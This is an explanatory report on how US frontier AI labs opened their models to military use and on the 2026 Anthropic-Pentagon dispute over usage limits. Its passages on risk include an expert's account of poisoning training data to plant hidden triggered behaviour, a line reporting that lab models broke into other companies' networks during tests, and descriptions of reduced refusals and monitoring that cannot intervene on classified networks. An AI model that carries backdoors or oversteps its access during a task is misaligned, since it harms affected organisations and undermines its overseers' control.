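# US frontier AI labs and national security contracts

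## How the labs opened their models to military use, 2018 to June 2025

The US frontier labs, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. At the start of 2024, OpenAI and Meta banned military use of their models, and Google still had its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons. Eighteen months later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all had agreements with the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), and Meta had allowed the Pentagon's contractors to use its models. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over how far a supplier may limit what the military does with its product, and the dispute went to court.

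### Customers, policies and networks

The buyers are the military services, the Pentagon's own offices and the intelligence agencies, some of which are part of the Pentagon. Labs often reach them through contractors. Palantir sells software that combines scattered data for analysts and commanders, Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing, and Lockheed Martin and Anduril build weapons and supporting systems. Labs go through these firms because companies supplying software for high-security work need accreditation, as Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) explained. Accreditation is slow to get, and the contractors already have it.

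What an agency can do with a model depends as much on where the model runs as on what its developer permits. A usage policy is a developer's published set of rules on what customers may do with its models, and a contract can loosen or tighten those rules for a particular customer. A classified network is a government computer network approved for secret or top secret information, and a model cannot work on secret documents until someone has installed it, with approval, on a network cleared to hold them. The Pentagon grades cloud systems by "impact level". Levels 4 and 5 are for sensitive but unclassified data, level 6 is for data up to secret, and top secret work needs separate approvals. If a usage policy forbids weapons work, that rule still applies on a secret network, at least on paper.

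### Google leaves Project Maven

The labs' caution followed an earlier dispute at Google over Project Maven, a Pentagon program begun in 2017 to identify objects in drone video using machine learning. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter protesting the company's work on the program, and in June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract. Days later it published AI principles that ruled out several applications, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google said it would continue working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. Palantir took up Maven (Fortune, 2024).

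### OpenAI drops a phrase, Anthropic writes exceptions

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The rewritten policy removed "military and warfare", as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) first reported. It told users not to harm themselves or others, and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example of harm, but it no longer banned military customers as a class, so an army could use ChatGPT for paperwork, purchasing or code.

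OpenAI first said the rewrite was for clarity, then gave a more specific reason. It was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and it said in a statement carried by Army Technology that the old wording left unclear whether such work was allowed. Critics thought the new wording also left much unclear. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written a paper with OpenAI researchers, told The Intercept that the emphasis had moved from safety to legality, and that much military activity is lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, expected the narrower word "weapons" to leave room for work on command and control systems, which direct weapons. OpenAI's first large defense partnership, eleven months later, was in roughly that area.

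Anthropic kept its general restrictions but made exceptions possible for certain government customers. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from June 6 of that year, prohibited producing or designing weapons, tracking people without their consent, and "battlefield management applications". It also allowed the company to sign contracts that tailored the restrictions to those customers' "public mission and legal authorities", if Anthropic judged the remaining safeguards adequate.

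The same month Anthropic announced that it had used the clause to let selected agencies use Claude, its model, for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, including uncovering covert influence or sabotage campaigns and warning of possible military activity. It kept its bans on designing or using weapons, on disinformation, on censorship and on malicious cyber operations. The exceptions covered only models at the second level of the company's own risk scale, which at the time were all the models it had released. Two of them, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, went on sale in the AWS marketplace for the intelligence agencies. Anthropic said it made the exceptions because AI, used responsibly, could help elected governments serve their constituents and promote peace and security.

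By January 2026 these exceptions had grown, and the terms for the Pentagon's suppliers also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court also found that the Pentagon's version of the policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, the two restrictions at the center of the later dispute. The public policy of June 2024 uses neither phrase, but its broader bans on weapons and on tracking people covered similar conduct.

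### Llama, in Beijing and in Washington

Meta, by contrast, publishes the weights of its Llama models, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone can download them and run the models on their own machines. The license prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters investigation published on November 1, 2024, showed that this prohibition had not stopped researchers in China from adapting Llama for military purposes. Six Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body, had built a tool called ChatBIT on an early Llama model. They had tuned it to gather and process intelligence and answer military questions, and hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command decisions.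 In a separate paper, researchers at a state aircraft maker described using Llama 2 to train electronic warfare strategies.

It is doubtful that the Chinese army gained much. Pomfret and Pang could not confirm ChatBIT's abilities, and the paper did not specify whether anyone had put the model into service. ChatBIT's developers had added only 100,000 military dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens, or fragments of text, used to train a modern model. Meta said that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorized and violated its policy, but it had few ways to enforce that policy.

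Three days later, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) that US agencies working on defense and national security could now use Llama, as could the private companies supporting them. He named fourteen partners. Oracle was using Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster. Scale AI, a data company, was adapting it for tasks such as planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities.

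Meta made an exception to the prohibition, which still applied to everyone else. NDTV reported that the exception also covered similar agencies and contractors in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In September 2025 Meta extended access to France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, and to NATO and European Union institutions.

Clegg's stated reason was that Meta, as an American company, wanted to support the security and prosperity of the United States and its closest allies. He added that some open model would become the world's standard in any case, and that an American one was preferable to a Chinese one. He did not mention ChatBIT in the post. The program already had fourteen partners and working applications, so it must have been under way well before the Reuters report of November 1, although the timing could suggest that Meta was responding to that report.

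### Claude on a secret network

On November 7, 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and AWS announced a partnership to give US intelligence and defense agencies access to Claude. Anthropic provided models from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families. Officials would use them in Palantir's AI Platform, according to the press release carried in TechPowerUp's *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS* (2024). AWS supplied the cloud infrastructure and SageMaker, a service for running models.

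Claude ran in a Palantir environment, supported by AWS, that was accredited at Impact Level 6, so it could work with information classified up to secret, one step below top secret. According to TechPowerUp, the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's computing, had given that accreditation to only a few companies, including Palantir and AWS. Anthropic did not need to build its own classified data center. An analyst would open Palantir's software on a secret network and ask Claude, for instance, to find patterns in a large body of data or speed up a document review. The companies said the arrangement would help officials make better-informed decisions in time-sensitive situations while "preserving their decision-making authorities". Anthropic said it aimed to bring responsible AI to classified environments and improve analysis there.

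Meta and Anthropic had reached the same customers in the same week by opposite routes, which leave a developer with different kinds of control. Lockheed Martin (2024) built Llama into a text tool that runs "on premises", meaning on the company's own computers. Once the weights are there, engineers' questions don't have to pass through Meta, so Meta cannot see, correct or stop the use. Users can also retrain the model for purposes that the license forbids, a problem that RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, raised in discussing ChatBIT. Meta's only remaining control is the license, which might restrain Lockheed Martin somewhat but does very little to restrain a military institute in Beijing.

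With a hosted model, the customer sends questions to a copy that the developer or a cloud partner runs, and never receives the weights. On its ordinary commercial service, Anthropic monitors for violations and can throttle, suspend or end a customer's access. It can do little of this on a classified network. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limits on the Pentagon's use were "purely contractual", and that Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means or directly see what the Pentagon did with the model. Anthropic also said in a filing to a federal appeals court that it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The company had an interest in saying so, since the Pentagon had by then accused it of being able to interfere, but the government later backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a back door.

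A model hosted on a secret network is therefore more like a downloaded one than the word "hosted" suggests. Anthropic could still choose its customers, which Meta could not do after publishing its model's weights. Anthropic could also hold customers to a contract and decide how to train the model before handing it over.

### Anduril, and the end of Google's pledge

OpenAI set out its approach to national security in October 2024, on the day the White House issued a memorandum on the subject. On December 4 it announced a partnership with Anduril to improve defenses against drones. The companies planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats and operations and combine them with Lattice, Anduril's software platform. The models would pull together fast-moving data and reduce the workload of human operators so that US and allied forces could "detect, assess and respond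 to potentially lethal aerial threats in real-time", according to the press release reproduced in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the work would protect American military personnel and help the national security community use the technology responsibly. The companies did not disclose the financial terms, according to Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?* (2024).

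OpenAI's policy still forbade using its services to develop or use weapons. Whether that ban covers a model that helps an operator respond to an incoming drone depends on what counts as part of the weapon, which was Suchman's point in January. This is an easier case than most because the announced purpose was defensive and the target was a machine, but it is still work on a combat system.

Google gave up its 2018 pledge on February 4, 2025, when it deleted the list of AI applications it would not pursue, which included weapons and surveillance. In the company's announcement, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, justified the change by arguing that democracies should lead amid global competition over AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. The new principles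 promise human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. Employees who object to a weapons or surveillance project can therefore no longer cite a specific ban and must argue that the project violates a general standard.

### Products for government: Claude Gov and OpenAI for Government

In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models only for US national security customers. The Pentagon had been using them through partners' platforms since March. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cited a person familiar with the product as saying that the models could run in top secret environments, a higher classification level than under the Palantir arrangement of November 2024. Anthropic itself had received a top secret facility clearance by the time of the 2026 dispute, after 18 months of vetting and with its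 usage restrictions in force.

Anthropic wrote that, compared with public Claude, its Claude Gov models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and are better at reading intelligence and defense documents, at languages that matter to national security, and at interpreting cybersecurity data. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), its account as a party to the lawsuit, says Claude Gov is also less likely to refuse requests about military operations and threat analysis.

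A model's refusals come from its training, so changing a contract does not change them. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic had to work with the agency and outside partners to fix this. An intelligence agency with a signed exception for foreign intelligence analysis would have had the same problem if the model refused to process a document marked secret.

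The commercial Claude has monitoring safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Claude Gov has a reduced version, which gives each prompt a risk score, but that Anthropic cannot read the scores and the safeguard cannot affect the model's behavior. Anthropic says that the Claude Gov models went through the same safety testing as its other models, and that it built them on feedback from government customers to meet "real-world operational needs".

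OpenAI followed on June 16 with OpenAI for Government, which gathered its existing public sector work under one name. That work included ChatGPT Gov, a version of its chatbot launched in January for government agencies, and projects with the national laboratories, the Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA and the Treasury. The program also offered custom models for national security "on a limited basis". OpenAI (2025) said it started the program because better tools would help public servants cut red tape and spend more time serving the public.

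The program's first partnership was with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, under a contract worth up to $200 million. OpenAI's examples of uses were mostly administrative: health care for service members and their families, data on programs and purchasing, and cyber defense. The company said every use had to be consistent with its usage policies.

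## What the 2025 Pentagon contracts bought

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which is responsible for speeding up the military's use of AI, began on June 16, 2025. On July 14, CDAO announced three more agreements, with Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, the most it could pay. Contract records list xAI as AIQ Phase LLC.

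The labs would develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas" (CDAO, 2025). An agentic system takes actions as well as producing text. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) gives the example of an agent that can book hotels with your credit card as well as suggest a vacation itinerary, as a chatbot can. CDAO did not specify the mission areas, though Doug Matty, then its head, mentioned warfighting, intelligence and business systems.

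CDAO wanted the four awards to get the labs' own specialists working on military problems. Ordinary chatbot access mostly came through other channels. CDAO was already giving military commands and headquarters offices commercial models through an Army service, and had added other models to its existing data platforms, including the Maven Smart System.

The labs described the work differently. Anthropic planned to identify where AI could help most, build prototypes fine-tuned (trained further) on Pentagon data, and help defense experts anticipate how adversaries might use AI. *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025) is mainly about infrastructure: Google's AI chips, its data centers in the continental United States, and Agentspace, its product for AI agents. xAI launched a government business when it announced its contract, as OpenAI had done in June.

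### How a prototype agreement works

All four awards are prototype agreements, a kind of "other transaction", and so fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the standard rulebook for government purchasing. Officials and companies negotiate the terms from a "blank sheet of paper", according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. The Pentagon uses these agreements partly to attract companies new to defense work, which often dislike the ordinary rules on intellectual property and cost accounting.

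Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, the term "prototype" includes a pilot or a new military application of commercial technology, so a model already on sale to the public can qualify.

The process begins with a solicitation and an award. The law requires competition where practicable. The project must meet one of several conditions, such as significant participation by a company that is not a traditional defense contractor. For a project expected to cost between $100 million and $500 million, the head of the contracting office must also determine in writing that this type of agreement is essential to the project's success.

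The Pentagon's notices for OpenAI, Anthropic and AIQ Phase call their agreements "fixed amount". The Department of Defense's *DoD OT Guide* (2017) defines this as an agreement in which the company completes a project for a set price and payments do not depend on its cost records. The parties can tie payments to milestones, one of the structures that the *Contracting Cone*, a guide from the Pentagon's Defense Acquisition University, lists for such agreements. For example, the government might pay part of the price when the company delivers a test version and more when users have tried it. The notices do not give the labs' milestones.

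The two sides can add tasks or time to the agreement as the work proceeds. If the Pentagon chose the company competitively and judges that it completed the prototype successfully, it can give the company a production contract without a new competition. For production expected to cost more than $100 million, a senior official must also find that using this authority is essential to critical national security objectives, and must notify Congress's defense committees.

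A prototype can therefore lead to far larger sales. The Army gave Microsoft a production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets, then cut the program back after technical problems. GAO found that the Pentagon obligated more than $16 billion through prototype agreements in fiscal 2024 but did not know how many of them led to production. GAO also warned that the flexibility of these agreements can weaken oversight of costs. Ten of the 18 weapon programs it examined planned to move to standard contracts for production, which officials said would give them a better view of contractors' spending.

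### Ceilings and obligations

News reports usually gave the value of the awards as $200 million each, or $800 million together, but the obligation, which is the money the government has committed so far, can be much smaller. The Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 to OpenAI at the time of award, according to the notice reproduced by HigherGov, a database of government contracts. HigherGov lists the same sum for Anthropic and for AIQ Phase. If Google's award was the same size, the Pentagon initially committed about $8 million of a possible $800 million, or 1%. Breaking Defense pointed out at the time that the full total depended on CDAO exercising all its options, which was not guaranteed.

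When OpenAI's record was last modified, on March 31, 2026, its obligation had risen by only one dollar, to $1,999,999, and the end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027. HigherGov's entries for Anthropic and AIQ Phase date from August 2025, so they don't show whether those companies received more later.

Some of the labs' defense income came through separate agreements. In October 2025 U.S. Cyber Command, which conducts the military's operations in cyberspace, signed a one-year, $3.5 million agreement with OpenAI for training on an AI platform. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* (2026), Poulson calculated that this was about 75% more than CDAO had committed to the company. Poulson wrote that the agreement went unnoticed partly because of disclosure rules, under which other transaction agreements do not appear on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending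 site.

Even the $200 million ceiling is small for a company of OpenAI's size. Spread over two years, it comes to $100 million a year, or 1% of OpenAI's annualized revenue of $10 billion in June 2025. The same amount is about 0.5% of Anthropic's projected yearly revenue, which had reached $19 billion by March 2026, according to a Financial Times report that Poulson cited. Direct payments can hardly explain why the labs wanted these agreements. The chance to win production contracts and learn what the military needs seems a better explanation.

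### What the labs agreed to do

The public announcements gave few details of the work. In September 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described more than 400 pages of contract documents, including the original agreements with all four labs and some later modifications. The Intercept had obtained the documents by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The general aim of the work was to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making".

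Much of the work consisted of exchanging information. The labs could receive test datasets for military uses, briefings on operations and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. In return, they would comment on those plans, report on how their models performed, and forecast where the technology was heading. Google's agreement also called for briefings, some classified, on how US adversaries use AI, and for seminars on responsible deployment.

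Engineers and policy experts from each lab would join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis or decision. The labs would also carry out "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" to try to predict what dangers their next models might bring. The Pentagon hoped this work would help it and the labs refine models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems".

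Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge research fellow who studies AI in military conflict, told Biddle that the terms had engineers working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. She also thought the mention of autonomous systems cast doubt on the "red lines" against autonomous weapons that OpenAI and Anthropic later publicly drew. The documents clearly support her claim of close collaboration, but the second claim is harder to establish because "autonomous systems" can also mean unarmed drones or network-defense software, and the quoted passage does not mention weapons. OpenAI replied that its signed agreement rules out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions or directing autonomous weapons. The other three labs did not comment.

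Later versions of the contracts added deliverables, but the government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also redacted the entire text of the "System Oversight" section in OpenAI's February 2026 amendment for classified networks. The Google and xAI documents released so far have no such section, but that is little evidence about whether their classified agreements include one, because The Intercept was still waiting for equivalent documents on the other labs' classified work.

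The Pentagon therefore got mostly expertise and early versions of tools for its first $8 million or so. Some of the tools were closer to operational use than others. Metz (2026) reported in *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* that until late February 2026, Anthropic was the only company that had supplied the Pentagon with AI for classified systems. But Biddle reported that the prototypes became the basis for the tools the Pentagon later deployed on its classified networks.

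### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

One of the released documents, an expanded version of OpenAI's contract numbered P00003, led to a dispute over what the company had agreed to. Its deliverables included testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models "designed for national security use cases" with "minimal refusal rates". The clause did not specify which requests the models should stop refusing. OpenAI and the government signed a separate document on February 6, 2026, indicating agreement to an expanded P00003, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026).

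OpenAI denied accepting the clause. Nate Evans, a spokesperson for the company, said the document appeared to be an earlier Pentagon draft, and that OpenAI had rejected the wording and the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. However, The Intercept had requested only final, executed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft.

The government's account changed several times. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested the document might be a draft but was unsure how it came to be released. Days later, the lawyer said it "was not the final version" and that the correct one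 would follow, but gave no date.

Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesperson, later said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". His statement is narrower than OpenAI's denial, because a contract that contained the phrase in early February could have been replaced by the end of the month. The version that OpenAI signed on February 27 has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government redacted the text beneath it.

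The lawyer's first answer and the absence of draft marks favor The Intercept's reading. The February 6 signature is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is on a separate document and does not show which text of P00003 OpenAI had accepted. The executed version would settle the matter, but neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon had released it when The Intercept published its article. The Intercept disclosed that it has a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for the clause.

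It is less clear how much the clause would have changed. Khlaaf, now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organization, told The Intercept that minimal refusal probably meant "little or no safeguards". The phrase could also mean removing refusals that interfere with legitimate work, as Anthropic had done for classified material with Claude Gov. The wording in P00003 was broader and was not limited to a type of material or task. A developer may be unable to see how the military uses its model on a classified network, where refusals are one of the few safeguards that can still work while the model is in use.

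### Testing, and who judges the risks

Khlaaf had criticized the awards from the start, telling DefenseScoop in the summer of 2025 that proper testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the Pentagon had allowed for these contracts (*Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*). She noted that the Pentagon had recently halved the office overseeing operational testing. She thought public test results suggested that the four companies' models would fall short of the usual standards for critical military systems.

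Khlaaf was concerned about attacks as well as mistakes. If the Pentagon fine-tunes a model on sensitive data, an outsider may be able to recover some of that data from the model's answers. An adversary could also plant material in the public web pages that labs use for training, to create hidden behavior that appears only under certain conditions. As proof that a developer can push a model toward a particular view, Khlaaf cited xAI's Grok, which had recently praised Hitler after xAI changed the model's standing instructions. Even administrative uses worried her, because small errors in routine documents can carry over into intelligence and military decisions.

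A defense official answered that the Pentagon would assess the models' risks and opportunities during prototyping and manage risk throughout. The official would not say whether anyone had vetted the models before the awards. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, called the reply a missed opportunity to explain how the Pentagon would work with the labs on testing. He favored experimenting, but said that operational use required confidence based on tests by both the companies and the government.

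Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it conducts "rigorous safety testing" and cited an international certification and public rankings of resistance to manipulation. It gave no details of testing with the Pentagon and said it does not share its model weights. The other three labs did not respond.

The Pentagon's answer is reasonable for a true experiment, since one purpose of a prototype is to find out whether something works, but it is much weaker once people rely on the results. The law lets the Pentagon judge for itself whether a prototype has succeeded, and the Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* argued that outsiders know too little about the military's AI systems to scrutinize them properly.

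Khlaaf raised a related objection to the contracts' risk forecasting. In the documents, the Pentagon justifies asking the labs by saying they have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and can see what is coming next, which could help it avoid surprises. Khlaaf told Biddle that the labs' forecasts so far had contained little evidence and favored risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. She considered it a conflict of interest for companies to report on the dangers of their own products, and wanted independent assessments instead. She also pointed to recent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests.

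The labs know things that an outside assessor would struggle to learn, especially about their unreleased models. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to ask for their forecasts, but not to rely on them alone. The released passages describe the forecasts as a way to inform the Pentagon and do not give the labs the final decision on whether a system is safe. How much the Pentagon relies on the forecasts in practice depends on its own testing, about which it has disclosed very little. OpenAI's statement to Biddle defended its limits on use but did not address the forecasts, and the other labs did not reply.

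## The 2026 break over "all lawful uses" and the agreements that followed

The dispute grew out of negotiations that Anthropic and the Pentagon began in September 2025 over whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform where military and civilian staff can use commercial models for unclassified work. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in one of its later lawsuits, the Pentagon insisted for the first time on an "all lawful uses" contract term. This term lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows, with no further limits set by the developer. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

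Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, represented the Pentagon in the negotiations, and chief executive Dario Amodei represented Anthropic. In early December, Michael asked Amodei to suppose that hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. He asked whether Anthropic would refuse because of its ban on autonomous weapons. According to administration sources in Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Sources on the other side said that Anthropic had made an offer on missile defense.

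Michael later told a court that, at a December 4 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would need to call the company in real time for an exception. Anthropic denies ever asking for a role in approving operations. The two accounts are closer than they sound, because a commander with minutes to decide could reasonably see having to request an exception as a veto, even though a supplier would see granting one as a concession.

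### The January strategy and the Maduro raid

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy that made the Department of War's position in these talks a rule for every supplier (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services within 180 days, by July 8. He wrote that the military must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Defense One (2026) explained that a use of AI would then have to meet only the legal standard that the Pentagon applies to force in general, not a higher one for machines.

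Much of the strategy is about speed. Hegseth wanted new models on military systems within 30 days of their public release, and considered moving too slowly a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not fully follow people's intentions. One of the seven priority projects would develop AI agents for tasks ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. The last use is close to what Anthropic wanted to exclude, though Hegseth did not write that machines would make the decision alone.

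US forces' capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3 had by then added to the tension. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cited two sources who said the military had used Claude during the raid as well as in preparing for it. Axios could not confirm what Claude did. The military had previously used it to analyze satellite images and intelligence.

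A senior administration official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether the military used its software in the raid, which officials took as a sign that the company might disapprove. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes a March podcast in which Michael said Anthropic had put the question to Palantir. He worried that a guardrail or a refusal could leave troops at risk in the next such operation. He went to Hegseth, and the Pentagon's leaders realized how much they depended on one supplier.

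Anthropic said it had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners such as Palantir outside "routine discussions on strictly technical matters". The government later gave the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California little evidence about what appears to be the same episode. It cited an unnamed Anthropic executive's comment to a software vendor, but the record did not show whether the executive's concern was technical, legal or moral. The government identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the use, and it did not dispute that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the break that Anthropic had no objection. Michael had better grounds for worrying about dependence, because Claude was then the only model available on the classified networks.

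### Hegseth's deadline and Anthropic's refusal

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. A supply-chain risk designation is a formal finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier's products from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it.

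Two days later, Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

Amodei objected to mass surveillance, arguing that where it is legal, the law has not caught up with AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. One record reveals little, but AI can automatically combine many of them into a full picture of a person's life, and can do this for huge numbers of people. Amodei supported using Claude for lawful foreign intelligence.

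Amodei's main concern about weapons was reliability. He accepted partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and thought that even fully autonomous ones, which select and engage targets with no human involved, might prove critical to national defense. But he considered current models too unreliable for fully autonomous use, and a danger to troops and civilians. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving their reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted. Amodei said that, as far as he knew, the two limits had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude. If the Pentagon preferred another supplier, Anthropic would help with the transition.

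The Pentagon objected to a company setting the limits at all. Michael told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon would follow existing laws but would not let suppliers set its operating rules. Breaking Defense (2026) reported him saying that the country already had robust surveillance laws, which had gone through the democratic process, and that the Pentagon had regulated autonomy for years. He gave the example of a drone swarm approaching a base too fast for people to react. In CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*, he said the Pentagon had offered compromises, and that "you have to trust your military to do the right thing".

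Michael also argued in a March 2 memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. But Anthropic has no such control over deployed copies of Claude, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. A developer could conceivably plant a flaw during training that the tests miss, but this is true of every lab, and the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind.

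The Pentagon's claim that existing rules already set the limits is only partly right. SecurityWeek reported Michael's complaint that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people" with its AI, so Anthropic's ban covered something the Pentagon considered lawful and wanted to be free to do. No law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons either, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth in July. The main limit is Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this is a Pentagon policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. Still, a gap in the law does not mean that a company should fill it, and the Pentagon can accept everything Amodei said about the gaps and still hold that elected officials should decide.

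### The designation and the removal order

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

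The formal notice, which reached Anthropic on March 4, was narrower. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it applied only where customers used Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, and left the vast majority of customers unaffected. Negotiations were also still under way. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic sued on March 9. Federal courts in California and Washington have since ruled in opposite ways, and the Washington case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

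A memorandum from Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave the military 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* dates it March 6, while the California court dates it March 5. Units could ask to keep Claude for "mission-critical activities" if they had no viable alternative, according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

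On April 2 Davies issued a nearly identical memorandum that moved the deadline from September 2 to September 29. Breaking Defense (2026) obtained a copy and noticed that she had dropped the description of Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk". The California court had temporarily blocked one of the designations a week earlier, which may explain the omission.

### Claude in the Iran war

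Removing Claude was difficult partly because the military was using it in a war. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month to start moving away from the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Stanley's statement is better evidence than the anonymous accounts of the Maduro raid because he is a named official and heads CDAO.

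Claude's role in Iran is much less clear. Ma reported that the military was still using Anthropic's products and that AI was helping it identify potential targets quickly, but did not say whether that AI was Claude. Claude was one of several components of Palantir's Maven software. In July, Warren was still asking Hegseth whether the Pentagon used AI to select targets, which tools it used and how it checked their accuracy. Claude could have been summarizing reports, ranking targets or doing something in between. Its error rate and how carefully people checked its output are also unknown.

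### OpenAI's agreement, clause by clause

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon for classified networks on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline, and published the main clauses a day later in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms and opposed designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It listed three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring.

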